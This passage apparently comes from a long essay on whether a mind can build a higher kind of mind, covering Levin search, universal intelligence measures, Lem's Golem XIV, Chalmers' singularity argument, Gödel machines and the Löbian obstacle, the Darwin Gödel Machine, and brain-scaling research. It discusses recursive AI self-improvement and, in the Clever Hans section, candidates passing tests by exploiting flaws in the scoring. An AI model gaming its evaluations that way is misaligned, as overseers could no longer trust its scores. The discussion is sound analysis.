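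A mind a qualitative step above the human level would also be unable to predict its own radically new ideas. MacIntyre imagined computers that could simulate a wide range of human behaviour, and held that they would be just as unable as people to predict radical new concepts.

### A test in place of a description

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. The law required a test on a voyage to the West Indies but did not specify how the method should work, so research could aim at the result without a description of the solution. The clockmaker John Harrison met the standard in the 1760s with a large watch that kept accurate time at sea, although many astronomers had expected the solution to come from the motion of the moon.

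In the early 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin extended this idea to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, with a single procedure that can search for them. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) describes solving such a problem as running an easy calculation backwards. Given a fast calculation *f* and a target *x*, the task is to find an input *w* for which *f*(*w*) = *x*. For example, if *f* takes a proof as input and outputs the theorem it proves, then *x* is the theorem and *w* is a proof of it.

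The search runs all programs side by side, because if it ran them one after another, it would get stuck on the first one that never stops. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues explain in *Frontier Search* that a program *l* bits long receives a share of the time proportional to 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its share. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. Whenever a program produces an output, the search checks it. If a program of length *l* can produce a solution in *t* steps, including the check, it will have had those steps once the whole search has run for about 2ˡ × *t* steps. The exact bound given by Sun and colleagues is at most twice that.

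Length and running time therefore trade off against each other. The search takes about as long to reach a 20-bit program that needs a billion steps as a 30-bit program that needs a million. The factor 2ˡ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. So if a fast method exists for some class of problems, even one that no human could think of, Levin search is slower than that method only by a fixed factor. But that factor can be very large. The table shows how long the search would take if the successful program needed only one second.

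| Length of the successful program | Factor 2ˡ | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years |
| 200 bits | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁵² years |

Two hundred bits is about 25 characters of ordinary text. A billion computers, each a billion times faster, would add only 60 bits to the length the search could reach in 12 days. Nobody knows how short a program for a mind could be, but the human genome contains about 6 billion bits, and even a millionth of that would be 6,000 bits.

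Levin search thus disproves the claim that research can aim only at what it can describe, but it offers no practical way to find a mind. It sets no limit on program length, and a failed candidate gives no hint of how close it came. It ranks candidates only by a preference for short, fast programs, and it fails at 200 bits because this leaves it almost completely blind. A searcher with a test but no description therefore also needs some guidance.

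Levin doubts that the factor has to be enormous. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some fairly efficient and universal way of guessing. Each extra bit a programming language takes to express an idea doubles the search time, so a language in which good ideas were short would make the search much faster. Levin suspects that brains have such a language built in, because people largely agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome, though he admits that this is "just a feeling".

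A search can also be guided by its earlier successes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* is a version of universal search that solves one task after another and reuses its old solutions. Suppose a searcher has built up a library of 1,000 routines, so that naming one takes about ten bits. A solution that would take 200 bits to write from scratch takes only 20 if it consists of two of these routines run one after the other, and the search is back to 12 days. In Schmidhuber's experiments, the system practised on simpler tasks and then learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with up to 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves. This is directed search, but it helps only if the new solution shares enough parts with the old ones, and people who believe in a qualitative step may expect that it would not.

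### Writing a test from below

Levin search must be given a test for whether a candidate is a solution. To search for a higher kind of mind, people would have to write that test themselves, without an example of such a mind to check it against.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that could apply to humans, animals and machines alike. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent acts, and the environment responds with observations and with a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Its score is

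Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that can be specified by a program and never pays out more than 1 in total. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

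Legg and Hutter show how the score would rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, also scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations does better than either. But it fails in an environment that rewards it only for doing something different from last time, because it ignores its own last action. A longer memory solves this. Another environment, a playground slide, requires foresight because climbing gives no reward and sliding down gives more than resting at the bottom. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and future, gets the highest possible score, but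 no computer could run it.

Each improved agent can do something its predecessor could not, and its score rises. Nobody has to describe how the agent works, because Legg and Hutter place no limits on its inner workings. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) add that a continuous score shows more about gradual progress than a pass-or-fail test. A searcher could use the score to tell whether it is getting closer to its goal.

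No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests testing an agent in a large sample of simulated environments instead, and Legg and Veness developed an approximation for real agents. But *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the formula gives a very high weight to the simplest problems. A new kind of mind that mastered a million tasks, each taking 1,000 bits to describe, would raise its score by at most 10⁻²⁹⁵, while losing one percent of the reward in a single 10-bit environment would lower it by about 10⁻⁵. A new ability would visibly change the score only if it helped across a large share of all complex environments.

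The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. AIXI scores highest by considering every possibility, which is purely a matter of scale. A qualitative step depends on what is feasible, so testers would have to give every candidate the same time and memory. Otherwise, an old kind of mind could score higher by running on a much bigger computer.

A simpler test is to set problems that no one has solved. Mathematics suits this test because software can check a proof line by line, however strange the reasoning, and the testers don't have to understand how anyone found it. The difficulty with the chiliagon doesn't arise either, since the statement of the theorem settles what would count as a proof. But an existing kind of mind may also pass. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. The four colour theorem went unproved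 for more than a century until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. Solving a problem that people have long failed to solve therefore doesn't establish a qualitative step, which requires doing something they could not feasibly do.

Testers could get closer by setting a series of increasingly large problems of the same type and measuring how the candidate's effort grows. If it grew far more slowly than with any known method, the candidate would have a method that people lack. Testers could then ask the candidate to explain it. If people learned the method, it would count as a discovery and not as evidence of a new kind of mind. If they still could not learn it after years of trying, the case for a difference in kind would be stronger, though they might still learn it later.

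A test can also fail a mind that deserves to pass, because the test reflects its designers' ideas of intelligence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers, and gives 58 as the next. An intelligence test would mark 58 wrong, and they think it should, because intelligent agents prefer the simplest explanation. But an explanation's simplicity depends partly on the language it is written in. Changing the computer on which K is defined changes the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. If it were 100 bits, though, the weight of a single environment could change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. A mind with very different concepts might give an answer that it finds simple but people find contrived,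 and lose marks for it.

Another assumption is that intelligence requires goals. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without a goal would be unobservable and of no practical consequence, while *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls the requirement debatable. A search built on this assumption could discard an intelligent candidate that had no interest in the reward, because it might score no better than random behaviour.

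Other candidates may pass by exploiting flaws in the test. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof, and a panel of experts found no trick. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse was responding to tiny movements its questioners unknowingly made, and that it failed when they didn't know the answer themselves. A search makes misleading passes more likely because it tries many candidates and keeps whichever score best, including any that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Pfungst varied the conditions, and testers can do the same with new tasks and independent checks. These methods may work less well against a candidate that is better at finding flaws than the testers are.

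### Survival as a test

Natural selection also relies on a test, which organisms pass by surviving and reproducing. The test does not describe a mind, and it is a worse test of intelligence than any of those above, since bacteria pass it without a brain and cuckoos pass it by getting other birds to raise their chicks. Human minds still evolved under it. A search can therefore reach a new kind of mind without a description of that mind, or even a test that only such a mind could pass.

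A defender of premise 2 could reply that tests written by people are different, because nobody can write a test that leads beyond its author. The novelist Stanisław Lem made a related claim, that such tasks can be solved only from above. Survival has one clear advantage over a written list of problems. Predators, prey and rivals also evolve, so the test gets harder as the candidates get better, and no author has to foresee how. But researchers can arrange something similar by making candidates compete or set problems for one another, and some searches have no fixed objective.

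Natural selection also favored small improvements along the way. Slightly better memory or communication could help an animal long before any of its descendants did science. Nobody knows whether the intermediate forms on the way to a higher kind of mind would do better on any test that people could write. If they would not, premise 2 would be right about research in practice, because researchers could not tell whether they were getting closer. But an evolutionary search run by people would have the same problem, since it also needs a way to decide which candidates to keep.

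## Can a mind build one of a higher kind than itself

Even with a good test for a higher kind of mind, people would need candidates to try it on. Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced people, so a mind can come from something less intelligent than itself. Those who hold that nobody can make a mind greater than their own must therefore mean that nobody can make a higher kind of mind *deliberately*. Chess programs that beat their programmers are only weak evidence against this narrower claim, since they do better at something people already do.

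The writer Kevin Kelly leaves this question open in The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*. People assume that ants and chimpanzees are not smart enough to make a mind smarter than their own, and humans may not be either. Humans can imagine a greater mind, but it is unclear whether they can design one. A mind might also build a smarter successor that cannot build a smarter one in turn. Kelly thinks the type of mind may matter more than its power, because a mind that is perfect for one way of thinking may be unable to get beyond it. Drawing on conversations with George Dyson, a historian of technology, he also describes a type of mind that cannot design a greater mind but can build a platform on which one emerges.

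### Golem's zones of silence

The most elaborate case for a limit is in a work of fiction, Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*. It consists mainly of two lectures by a supercomputer that the American military built as a strategist but that cares only for philosophy. The book first appeared in 1973, and Lem expanded it in 1981, according to *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych* (Palm, 2023), a Polish study of Golem's forecast for humanity.

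In the later lecture, Golem asks its audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon. Its IQ rises to 200, 300 and then 400, until the brain enters a "zone of silence", where it can no longer work as the weaker brain it was but cannot yet work as a stronger one. If it gets through, it works again at a much higher level until it reaches the next zone. Golem has crossed one zone, and a machine called Honest Annie has crossed at least one more. Golem does not know how many there are.

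Evolution cannot cross these zones, because an animal whose brain had stopped working would not survive to reproduce. On a fitness landscape, each zone is a valley too deep for any lineage to cross in small steps. Golem thinks that humans have stopped just below the first one. A brain needs outside help and fundamental reconstruction to get any further, and natural selection provides neither.

Golem provided its own help by splitting into a part that did the rebuilding and a part that was rebuilt. The first part gave the second a favourable world, so the second didn't have to survive in an indifferent one. But Golem could not know beforehand whether it was entering "a trap or a tunnel", and it maintains that a mind below the zone could not find this out from any general theory. It therefore left a rescue program running to revive it if the crossing failed. It learned only afterwards that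 the program could not have worked, since a mind that falls apart in the zone cannot be put back together. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, entered the same zone by another route, rose higher and got stuck. The engineers attributed this to a "schizophrenic defect".

A mind that crosses one zone may not be able to cross the next. Each zone has more than one way through, and some lead to forms of intelligence that can rise no further. Golem compares these forms to insects, which have produced more species than all other animals combined but remain limited by their external skeletons.

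Golem argues that only a mind already at the next level can solve the tasks that measure growth toward it. A mind can describe itself only as well as its current level allows, and planning the next level would take a better description. Golem compares this to a club whose entry fee is always more than the candidate is carrying. On this account, a mind can move up safely only after it has done so at full risk.

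Golem's account supports premise 2 of the argument for blind search, because a mind below the zone cannot describe what lies above it. But it contradicts the conclusion, because evolution is the one process that certainly cannot cross the zone, so any further ascent has to be a deliberate gamble. Golem remarks that this gamble closely resembles evolution, except that each individual makes the choices that natural selection makes for a species.

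None of this is evidence that the zones exist. Golem says that its proofs won't fit into human language, so the novelist doesn't have to supply them. The changes in brain architecture that Barron and colleagues describe may have begun as ways to save energy. If so, evolution reached several new kinds of brain without any period of paralysis. Golem could reply that these changes all happened below the first zone, but then there is no biological evidence for any zone.

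Lem said he shared many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of humans, though he held them less emphatically. He also shared its thesis that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, and pointed out that he had published it three years before Richard Dawkins. He rejected Golem's view that human emotions are redundant, and he never advocated that people stop being human to become more intelligent. He called the book's views "generally mine", but said he had wanted Golem to consider matters slightly beyond the limits of human thought. The zones of silence are probably best read as a speculation Lem took seriously rather than a theory he was prepared to defend.

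In the first lecture, Golem tells people that they will have to choose. They can accept knowledge they cannot understand from higher minds, or raise their own intelligence and cease to be human. Palm objects that Golem has no good reason to treat these options as mutually exclusive, since the two paths could cross or combine.

### Methods that can be extended

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was much more hopeful about what builders can do. He started from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. A machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good's argument needs a first machine above the human level, and Chalmers argued for one in three steps.

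1. If people create human-level artificial intelligence, they will do so by an extendible method, which means one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce a system more intelligent than any human.

Therefore human-level artificial intelligence will soon lead to something above it, unless a disaster or a decision to stop gets in the way.

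Chalmers pointed out that steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on step 1. He accepted step 1 because people can improve almost every program they write. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, its designers could refine the algorithm or let it learn for longer. They would not need to understand the better mind or be as intelligent as it. This directly answers the claim that the builder's level sets the limit, because the limit depends on how far the method can go.

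Some methods of making human-level minds cannot be extended to make more intelligent ones. Having children reliably produces human-level minds, but getting better at conceiving them would not make them more intelligent. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron has the same limit, because once the copy behaves like the original, making it more accurate will not make it more intelligent. Its owners could run it faster or make thousands of copies, but neither would produce a higher kind of mind. Chalmers replied that such a method would probably help researchers find one that can be extended, because they could experiment on the copies. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about research and does not follow from the method itself.

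The argument would also fail if human intelligence were at a limit, or on a local peak with no easy path to anything higher. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this. It would be odd if the limit on what people can build happened to lie exactly at their own level. But it would not be a coincidence if, as Golem argues, evolution pushes brains up to a barrier and then stops, because evolved minds would then usually be just below one. However, Golem also says that the human brain was stopped by its material, because protein limits how nerve cells can connect. A method that doesn't use protein might not face the same barrier.

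Getting from slightly above the human level to far above it requires a further assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines would improve forever but never become more than about 22 percent more intelligent than those designers.

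Neither calculation settles whether the machines would become a new kind of mind. Chalmers assumed for most of his argument that intelligence is a single quantity, and a system can move up a scale without gaining any ability that its predecessors lacked entirely. He also gave a version without the scale, which requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. A defender of blind search could accept that programming ability will grow enormously, yet deny that the ability that marks the next kind of mind will grow with it. Chalmers granted that such correlations are never trivial, and there is no way to check them for an ability that nobody has seen.

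### Proving that a successor is better

Golem's idea that minds can solve these tasks only from above comes partly from the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A theoretical machine named after Gödel helps show what such theorems do and do not rule out.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first issued in 2003, describes a program called a Gödel machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to his history of artificial intelligence, *2006* (2007), the original software must contain axioms, a utility function and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever the designers know about the environment. The utility function is a formula for what the machine should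 achieve, such as the total reward it can expect. The proof searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs, possibly with a variant of Levin search. When it finds a proof that running a program would increase utility, the machine runs that program, even if that program replaces the searcher.

A machine that accepted every small improvement might get stuck at a local optimum. Schmidhuber's machine avoids this because it must prove that rewriting itself now is better than continuing to look for other rewrites. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) concludes that any rewrite that passes this test is globally optimal. The paper adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That is true of provable rewrites, but people could still try a change that nobody can prove useful and find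 that it works.

Useful proofs of this kind are scarce. For example, an extra testing tool could make a software-writing program perform worse if the program had learned to work without it, even though the benefit may seem obvious. A proof would have to cover everything the program might do with the tool.

A logical difficulty would also remain however much computing time was available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and proves only true statements. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for a statement S that T already proves. T therefore cannot prove this for every statement. If it could, it would prove it for 0 = 1, and by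 Löb's theorem it would then prove the false statement 0 = 1 itself.

Now imagine an agent that acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it reasons like this:

1. If the successor takes an action, it will have proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

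Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving the second line in T. The agent could check an action by finding the proof itself, but a better successor is meant to find proofs that the agent hasn't found. It could also build a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because T can prove that some weaker systems are sound, but each later successor would then need a weaker system than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this decline, but none they considered fully satisfactory. Later work turned from proof to probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future beliefs, though it is far too slow to use.

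The obstacle is not specific to higher minds. An agent in this position cannot approve even an exact copy of itself by such reasoning. Nor does the obstacle prevent anyone from building a stronger reasoner, which can be remarkably easy. It is enough to take T and add a single axiom, which says that T is consistent. T cannot prove this, so the new system proves more than T does. It also has much shorter proofs of some things that T could prove already. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that no computable function limits how much shorter such proofs can become. Some theorems that were out of reach in practice for a reasoner confined to T would therefore be within reach of its successor, which is what a qualitative step requires. (The known examples are contrived, and people who trust T have no trouble accepting the new axiom, so this is not a new kind of mind in any interesting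 sense.)

A builder could instead add the axiom that T is *inconsistent*. The resulting theory would be false but consistent. A reasoner confined to T cannot prove whether this axiom or the axiom that T is consistent is the true one. Golem is therefore right that certifying the next level may take resources from above that level. But Golem's stronger claim, that making the next move always takes richer means than the mind has, doesn't follow from Gödel's work.

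### Approving what one cannot predict

Anyone who could work out every move of a better chess player in advance could play as well as that player. Likewise, a builder cannot predict every choice of a successor that makes better decisions than the builder does, much as Popper argued that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge. The builder must therefore judge the successor on general grounds, without knowing what it will choose. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed this kind of judgment in 2015 under the name Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge.

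Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov, but they knew that it searched for moves that led to strong positions, so they had good reason to expect strong play. Forecasts about higher minds have a similar limit. Palm connects Golem's prophecy with Vinge's idea that lower minds cannot foresee what higher ones will do, but notes that this applies only to actions the lower minds cannot comprehend. Lower minds may still be able to predict the rest.

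It is easier to find general reasons to expect a change to help than to prove that it will. Deep Blue's programmers could watch it play and correct it when it lost, whereas a Gödel machine must prove that a change to its own code is useful before making it. It is therefore more likely to make changes that are easy to prove useful. If a new routine gives exactly the same answers as the old one in less time, the proof may be fairly simple, because it doesn't have to justify any new decisions. But such a change only adds speed. The hardest rewrites to prove useful are those that lead to decisions the old program could never have reached, and a qualitative step would require such a rewrite.

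### Trial in place of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced proof with testing. Their program is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Because changing an agent's software is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that got better at coding would also get better at improving itself.

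The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with that single agent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent analyses records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks, and promising agents get larger sets of up to 200 tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

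Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench search took about two weeks. They then tested whether the best agents also did well with other language models, or on the benchmark that hadn't been used to evolve them.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
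|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gains are real, but the selection process made some of them look larger than they were, as one would expect when a search keeps whichever candidate did best on a small test. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full set. The first agent scored about 14 percent on both.

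Two further experiments each removed one part of the system. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never modified others. Scores rose early on and then levelled off. The other had no archive, so each new agent had to build on the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. The archive also kept agents that scored lower than their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

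Despite the name, the variation is deliberate, not blind. A parent examines where it failed and decides what to change, as Turing's experimenter did when tracing the cause of a weakness. Like Golem when it divided itself, the parent stays intact while it rebuilds a copy. The risk is much smaller than Golem's, because a failed modification wastes only a few hours of computing, whereas Golem could have lost its only mind. But the system discards any agent that can no longer edit code, so it can cross a dip in performance but not a zone of silence, in which the agent would stop working altogether. Its designers could change this by letting a working agent keep repairing a broken one.

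The system did not produce a new kind of mind. Its evolved agents could view a file line by line, replace a particular piece of text, remember earlier attempts, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These are better tools, a longer memory and more tries, and a qualitative step must be made without them. The underlying language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its abilities limit the whole system. They left for future work agents that could rewrite their own training program and so change the model. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed. Still, the evolved software mattered a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the first agent's software but solved about three times as many tasks in the evolved software.

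Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). This makes sense if the agent that codes best does not always produce the best descendants, a possibility the original assumption overlooked. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, without a separate round of evolution. Hyperagents (2026) goes furthest, because it can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this has led to gains in more than one domain.

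An editable procedure partly addresses the worry that a builder's fixed methods will limit what it builds. But higher scores alone don't show a change in kind, and SWE-bench could not show a step above the human level because human programmers have already solved its problems.

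## Would more computing power be enough

The agents that Zhang and colleagues evolved rewrote the software around a language model but did not change the model. Developers can also make the model bigger. Premise 3 of the argument for blind search is that more computing power alone would not produce a qualitative step. In one sense this is true by definition, because a finished mind remains the same kind of mind however fast it runs.

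But computing power can also make a mind larger before it starts learning. Unlike an ordinary brain with a notebook, a larger brain has its extra capacity while it learns, which may change what it can learn. Animal brains and artificial neural networks both provide evidence on whether greater size can produce a new kind of mind.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Until 2009, textbooks gave the human brain about 100 billion neurons, but nobody could say where the figure came from. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into an even mixture and counting the cells in samples. Her review of the results, *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), put the human total at 86 billion. A typical primate brain of the same weight would have 93 billion, so the human count is slightly low, if anything.

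Primates have an advantage over some other mammals because their brains can have more neurons with less added weight. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times heavier, because its neurons are also larger. For primates, the same increase makes the brain only 11 times heavier. A rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
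|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,500 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Elephants show that the total number of neurons cannot by itself explain intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The argument that more neurons produce more intelligence therefore depends on the cortex, where humans have nearly three times as many neurons as elephants.

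Comparisons among primates raise another difficulty. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, a review of what sets the human brain apart, gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, each about a third of the human number. But Herculano-Houzel points out that gorillas also have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and few people would say that gorillas are as far above baboons as humans are above gorillas. One suggested explanation is possible, though cell counts cannot confirm it. Neurons work in combination, so the same ratio could matter more in a brain that is already large, and abilities might appear once the number of neurons passes a threshold.

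Anatomists also disagree about whether the brain's proportions changed. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later study of the cell counts, found that the human cortex has the share of neurons expected in a primate. But *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites older figures in which the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. If those figures are right, the human brain is more than a uniformly enlarged ape brain.

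### Room for four items

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans gained new abilities through a general increase in information capacity, which is how much information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They argue that this increase is enough to explain language, mathematics, complex tools and other uniquely human abilities, without a separate adaptation for any of them.

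Cantlon and Piantadosi's main example is a repeating pattern. Nobody can see the repetition in ABAB after seeing only AB or ABA, so an animal that can keep only three items in mind will never find it. They checked this with a model that searches for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. If the program is shorter than the sequence, there is a pattern to learn. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, there was generally no shorter program, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also require keeping four items in mind. A small increase in memory could therefore make a whole class of rules learnable.

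Species differ greatly in basic learning. In one task, an animal has to pick the odd one out of three objects. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208, but six-year-old children took 96. Another study compared a bonobo and a child, raised with similar exposure to language, from the age of two. Over nine months the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", but had trouble with requests that named two things at once, such as peas and sweet potatoes. This looks more like a shortage of memory than a complete lack of grammar.

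Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to the theory of computation. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the length of its input, it can do no more than a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which loses track of deeply nested brackets. With a little more memory, it can exceed that limit. The theorem is a good illustration but weak evidence about brains, because it concerns memory that grows with the input. Apes and people both have a fixed amount of memory, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. People get lost after about two levels of nesting, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

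### Relations between relations

The opposing view is that humans have a mechanism that other animals lack. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that animals can learn relations they perceive, such as which of two objects is larger, but only humans reason about relations between relations. A young child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. To do this, the child has to separate the role "home of" from whatever fills it. Penn and colleagues accept that this ability evolved gradually, but say that no other living species has it.

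Some animals appear to pass tests of whether they understand sameness. After seeing the pair AA, they choose BB over CD, and after seeing EF, they choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can do this by judging how varied each display looks, without any idea of sameness. In an experiment they describe, two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons matched, but did no better than chance when they differed. This can be explained by entropy, a common measure of variety. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits of entropy, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is much closer to the zero bits of identical icons.

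This result is hard to explain with a simple capacity view, because two icons take less memory than sixteen. But three orangutans and a gorilla later passed a two-item version without training in symbols. Penn and colleagues think these apes may have been judging variety too.

Penn and colleagues also used a computer model of analogy called LISA, which keeps roles and their fillers apart by the timing of signals between artificial neurons. Because this mechanism was so hard to build, they thought it unlikely that larger brains or greater processing capacity alone would produce the ability to separate the two. That inference now looks weaker. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake* with Penn) and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems they tested, though nobody had designed it to separate roles from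 fillers. But Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT models did much worse when the problems used a scrambled alphabet, while people still did well. GPT-3 had also learned from text by people who already used analogies, so its success doesn't show that a larger ape brain would have discovered them.

The neurobiologist William Calvin proposed a different specialisation. In *The Emergence of Intelligence*, Calvin (1994) thought that the size of the cortex only partly explained human intelligence. Flattened out, a rat's cortex would cover a stamp, a monkey's a postcard, a chimpanzee's one sheet of typing paper and a human's four. He suggested that human ancestors also acquired machinery for planning sequences, such as the movements of a throw. A throw is over too quickly to correct, so the brain must plan all of it in advance. Doubling the distance to the target makes the time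 window for letting go eight times narrower. Averaging over more neurons reduces timing errors only by the square root of their number, so eight times the precision takes 64 times as many neurons. The same machinery could also have served syntax, music and long-term plans.

Some stroke patients who lose language also have trouble with new sequences of hand and arm movements, which supports a link between the two abilities. But in Calvin's own account, accurate throwing requires many more neurons. A specialisation can begin as a local increase in quantity, so the specialisation and quantity views are less opposed than they seem.

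### Telling the two views apart

Researchers could test the views by comparing apes and children with the same measured memory on a task that involves few items and can't be solved by judging variety. If the apes failed where the children succeeded, capacity could not be the whole explanation. If success depended on memory regardless of species, the case for a separate mechanism would be much weaker. The apes would also need some equivalent of the children's years of language and teaching. Replying to Penn and colleagues in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggested that animals might show more advanced relational thought if people gave them the experiences that lead children to it.

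The comparison requires an agreed measure of capacity, but none exists. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people. Five is more than the four items that are supposed to matter. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure and can vary with the material. Unless researchers choose the measure beforehand, they could blame almost any failure on too little capacity.

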